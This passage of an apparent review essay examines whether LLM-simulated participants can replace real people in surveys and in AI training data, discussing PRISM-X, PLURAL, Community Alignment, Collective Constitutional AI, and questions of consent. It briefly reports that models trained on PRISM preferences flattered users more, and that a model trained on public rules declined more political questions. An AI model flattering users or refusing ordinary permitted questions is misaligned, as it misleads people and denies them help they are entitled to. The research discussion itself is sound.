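PRISM-X also tested how accurately simulated users reproduce real people's preferences. Each returning participant talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using the person's demographics and their own description of their values. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones. But they picked the same favourite as the person they represented only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

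Simulated users also favoured different subjects, such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and immigration to the UK. PRISM-X suggests that safety training discourages models from starting conversations on sensitive topics. The simulator was GPT-4o, an old model, and a better one might raise abortion as often as people do, but it still couldn't give or refuse consent on anyone's behalf.

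Agnew and colleagues raise another objection that they think would hold even if models improved. They argue that researchers can interpret people's answers because they can imagine trading places with them. If an alien pressed 2 on a seven-point scale, nobody would know whether it had expressed a preference. This objection is less convincing for training data, because a developer doesn't need to imagine being a model if members of the group answer the same questions and their answers match the model's. The objection is a good reason to require that comparison, but the comparison tests accuracy, which could improve with better models.

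The Pew Research Center's policy rests on both arguments. "We only interview real people", says Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, in the center's *Q&A* on threats to polling. The center experiments with simulated respondents but doesn't use them in its reporting. Kennedy criticises the simulated respondents' errors, but also says that asking real people is a core point of polling, even if AI learns to imitate them more accurately.

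### When simulating people is cheaper than asking them

eWEEK reports that governments are increasingly using AI to anticipate public reactions, such as rural voters' views on climate legislation and neighbourhoods' responses to zoning reforms. People have an especially strong claim to a say in such decisions. eWEEK warns that simulated consultation could gradually displace real consultation when budgets are tight. *Cognitive Digital Twins* adds that institutions may prefer simulation because real people are more resistant.

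Developers of training data face a similar temptation to replace people with simulations. One paper in Agnew and colleagues' review reported that using a language model costs about a thirtieth as much as paying crowdworkers. A company with a million simulated people may find it hard to justify paying a thousand real ones. If many companies reason this way, they will also have fewer recent human answers to check the simulations against.

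This worry is plausible, but none of these works measures whether organisations recruit fewer people once they can simulate them. PRISM-X provides the closest evidence, noting that researchers typically test methods for personalising models on simulated users instead of the people the methods are meant to serve.

### The case for simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, defend simulation as a source of both research findings and training data. They point out that human data also has serious faults. People who answer surveys differ from those who refuse, and many give answers that sound good. Research with people is also expensive, which excludes researchers in poorer countries, and researchers cannot test some things, such as a large policy change, on people first.

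Anthis and colleagues' best evidence is a set of 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. After adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions of the average effects had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's predictions. A correlation of 0.91 means that GPT-4 predicted about 83% of the variation, not the 91% that Anthis and colleagues state. GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how effects differed between demographic groups, which matters more to a developer who wants diverse views.

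Anthis and colleagues also respond to the objection about participation. They say they have never seen anyone propose relying "entirely" on technology, which is what they take critics to be arguing against. But the objection applies to any single project that uses simulations in place of people. Agnew and colleagues quote Argyle and colleagues' suggestion that researchers could use language models "in the absence of human data", and a project run that way has no human participants. Anthis and colleagues accept that simulation could reduce people's opportunities to earn money as research participants.

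**Recruitment misses small groups too.** Many communities are even harder to reach than Malaysia and Zimbabwe, where Agarwal and colleagues couldn't find enough evaluators. A developer may have to choose between simulating such a community and leaving it out. Simulation could at least train the new model to recognize that the community's views exist. But models are often trained on little text by such people, so the simulation may be poor too. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) calls for particular scrutiny when researchers simulate vulnerable or hard-to-reach people. It also asks why they wouldn't put the effort of a careful simulation into collecting human data instead. Simulating a group also makes it look as if someone had consulted it, which hides an absence that would be visible in a survey.

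**Taking part can be dangerous.** A member of a banned religion could go to prison if a data set revealed who they were. Agnew and colleagues concede that inaccuracy doesn't defeat this argument for simulation, because a researcher might accept a worse answer to keep people safe. It is the best reply to their objection, but applies only to people who face such risks. It also fails if the developer builds the persona from a real person's traceable words. People may also disagree about which risks are worth taking. Members who have left the country, or an organisation the community trusts, could say whether the community wants to be simulated.

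**Simulation can help developers choose what to ask real people.** A developer could simulate hundreds of groups, find the questions on which they seem to disagree and spend the recruitment budget on those. The 12 social scientists who tried the tool in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) valued it for trying out studies before recruiting anyone, but stressed that simulated results can't replace human evidence. This reply is compatible with the objection as long as the developer then asks people. But a simulation can reveal only the disagreements it contains. Researchers relying on PRISM-X's simulated users would have studied remote work when people wanted to talk about abortion. The developer should therefore spend part of the budget on open questions that no model has chosen.

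### Whether answering a survey is consent to training

A developer can also reply that real people have already taken part. PLURAL starts from people's own survey answers, so its data is not purely invented. The national samples behind it usually have at least 1,200 respondents and represent their countries better than volunteers on a website do.

Wang and colleagues gave language models the records of people who had agreed to answer a survey, and call this "a use that consent did not anticipate". They processed one survey's records only on their own machines, sent outside companies only data that was already public, and invented the respondents in their printed examples. These precautions protect privacy, but the people surveyed still haven't consented to this use.

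Consent agreements differ in what reuse they allow. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a Lithuanian questionnaire whose consent statement allowed academic reuse of anonymised, aggregated data. Those terms don't cover commercial chatbots or personas built from one person's answers. Even this academic project publishes individual respondents' answers, which shows how easily reuse can go further than people might expect. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with brain recordings. Some agreements forbid attempts to identify people, while others are open-ended and may allow commercial use. Combining old data sets makes it harder to trace what each person agreed to.

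Permission from the organisation that holds the data wouldn't mean that the respondents had agreed. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), the terms of the World Values Survey, one of PLURAL's two sources, include using the data only for research, not redistributing the files and not investigating individual respondents. A company would need to find out whether training a product counts as research, and whether publishing examples written from one person's answers counts as redistribution.

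People who consent to a survey haven't necessarily consented to AI training on their answers, and even consent to training wouldn't cover everything a persona goes on to argue. PLURAL turned an elderly Indian respondent into a rice farmer, for example, and the respondent had no chance to correct the occupation or the persona's argument. A developer can reduce the problem by using only published percentages to decide how many examples should support each view, which requires no individual records. For new data, PRISM-X is a better precedent because it asked returning participants for consent to the new study and to linking it with their earlier answers.

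### Projects that asked real people

| Source | Who took part | What they could decide | What others decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personas | Nobody | Nothing | Everything |
| PLURAL | Existing survey respondents | Their survey answers | The situations and arguments |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid volunteers | Topics, ratings and a written description of how AI should behave | How to use the data |
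| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators | Which of four answers they preferred, and many of the prompts | Which answers to offer |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Proposed rules and votes on them | Which proposals to allow and how to combine them |

PRISM includes people born in 75 countries, but all of them speak English. Agarwal and colleagues note that over 65% are white and more than 40% come from the United States or Britain. In their PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues tested how much such imbalances could matter by letting random panels of 100 Americans choose a model for everyone. All-white panels chose models that suited the whole sample at least as well as those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white people worse. Real participation can therefore also produce good average results that obscure worse results for a minority.

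In PRISM-X, participants rated a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences 4.3 points higher out of 100 than the model without this training. But the models trained on PRISM preferences also flattered users more, so a model can give people what they prefer without preserving their moral views.

Community Alignment, the data set behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, covers only the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators often explained their choices. But annotators could choose only from the answers they were shown, so the variety of those answers mattered. When a model wrote four answers in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

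**Collective Constitutional AI** let people write the rules themselves. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, told participants that the results would train a chatbot, then collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and unsuitable statements, they had 275 left. They sorted voters into two opinion groups and gave each statement *s* the score

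∏<sub>*g*</sub> *P*(agree | *g*, *s*),

which multiplies together the estimated share of each group *g* that agrees. If 90% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is 0.54. The cut-off was about 0.72, so this statement would fail even if the first group were so large that 81% of all voters agreed.

The score protects a large minority from rules it dislikes, but it also removes rules that only one side wants. It does little for a small community, since ten people who all reject a rule lower agreement in a group of 400 by at most 2.5 percentage points. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore reasonably calls the process a kind of majority rule. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and couldn't check whether the sample matched the population by race.

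The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and people found it about as helpful as the model trained on the company's rules. But its answers matched those of every American political group slightly less closely, probably because the public had asked for impartiality and the model declined more political questions. People who have a say in a model's rules may not ask for it to express many moral views. Huang and colleagues also could not directly measure whether the model followed the public's rules, so participants couldn't easily hold anyone to those rules.

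### Divisions of labour that both sides accept

Defenders and critics of simulated participants both accept some uses for them. Anthis and colleagues support using simulations now for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where mistakes do less harm. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), a critical paper, accepts that simulations can complement human participants. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which tries to improve simulated surveys, says they should support human perspectives rather than replace them, and asks researchers to label all synthetic answers.

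Agnew and colleagues set stricter conditions. Participants would help decide the project's aims, including whether to use simulations at all. They would then keep checking whether the simulations represented them, with the power to object and seek redress.

Training data does not fit easily into these agreements. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) distinguishes exploratory uses from substitutive ones, where simulated people replace a human sample. A pilot study is exploratory, and the human study that follows can correct it. Persona-conditioned data is usually substitutive, because the new model learns directly from the simulated answers and no human answers have to be collected afterward.

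A developer could bring this method closer to the agreed uses by having personas draft the questions and a wide range of possible answers. Members of each group would choose among the answers, correct the reasons given in them and add what was missing, and their choices would decide what the model learns. Simulation would then give participants more to choose from, as the more varied answers did in Community Alignment.

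The two sides still disagree about projects that could recruit people but can't afford to. Anthis and colleagues hope simulations will eventually be good enough to carry out whole studies in such cases. Agnew and colleagues say that even with a perfect simulation, the developer would still need to ask the people concerned whether they were willing to be replaced.
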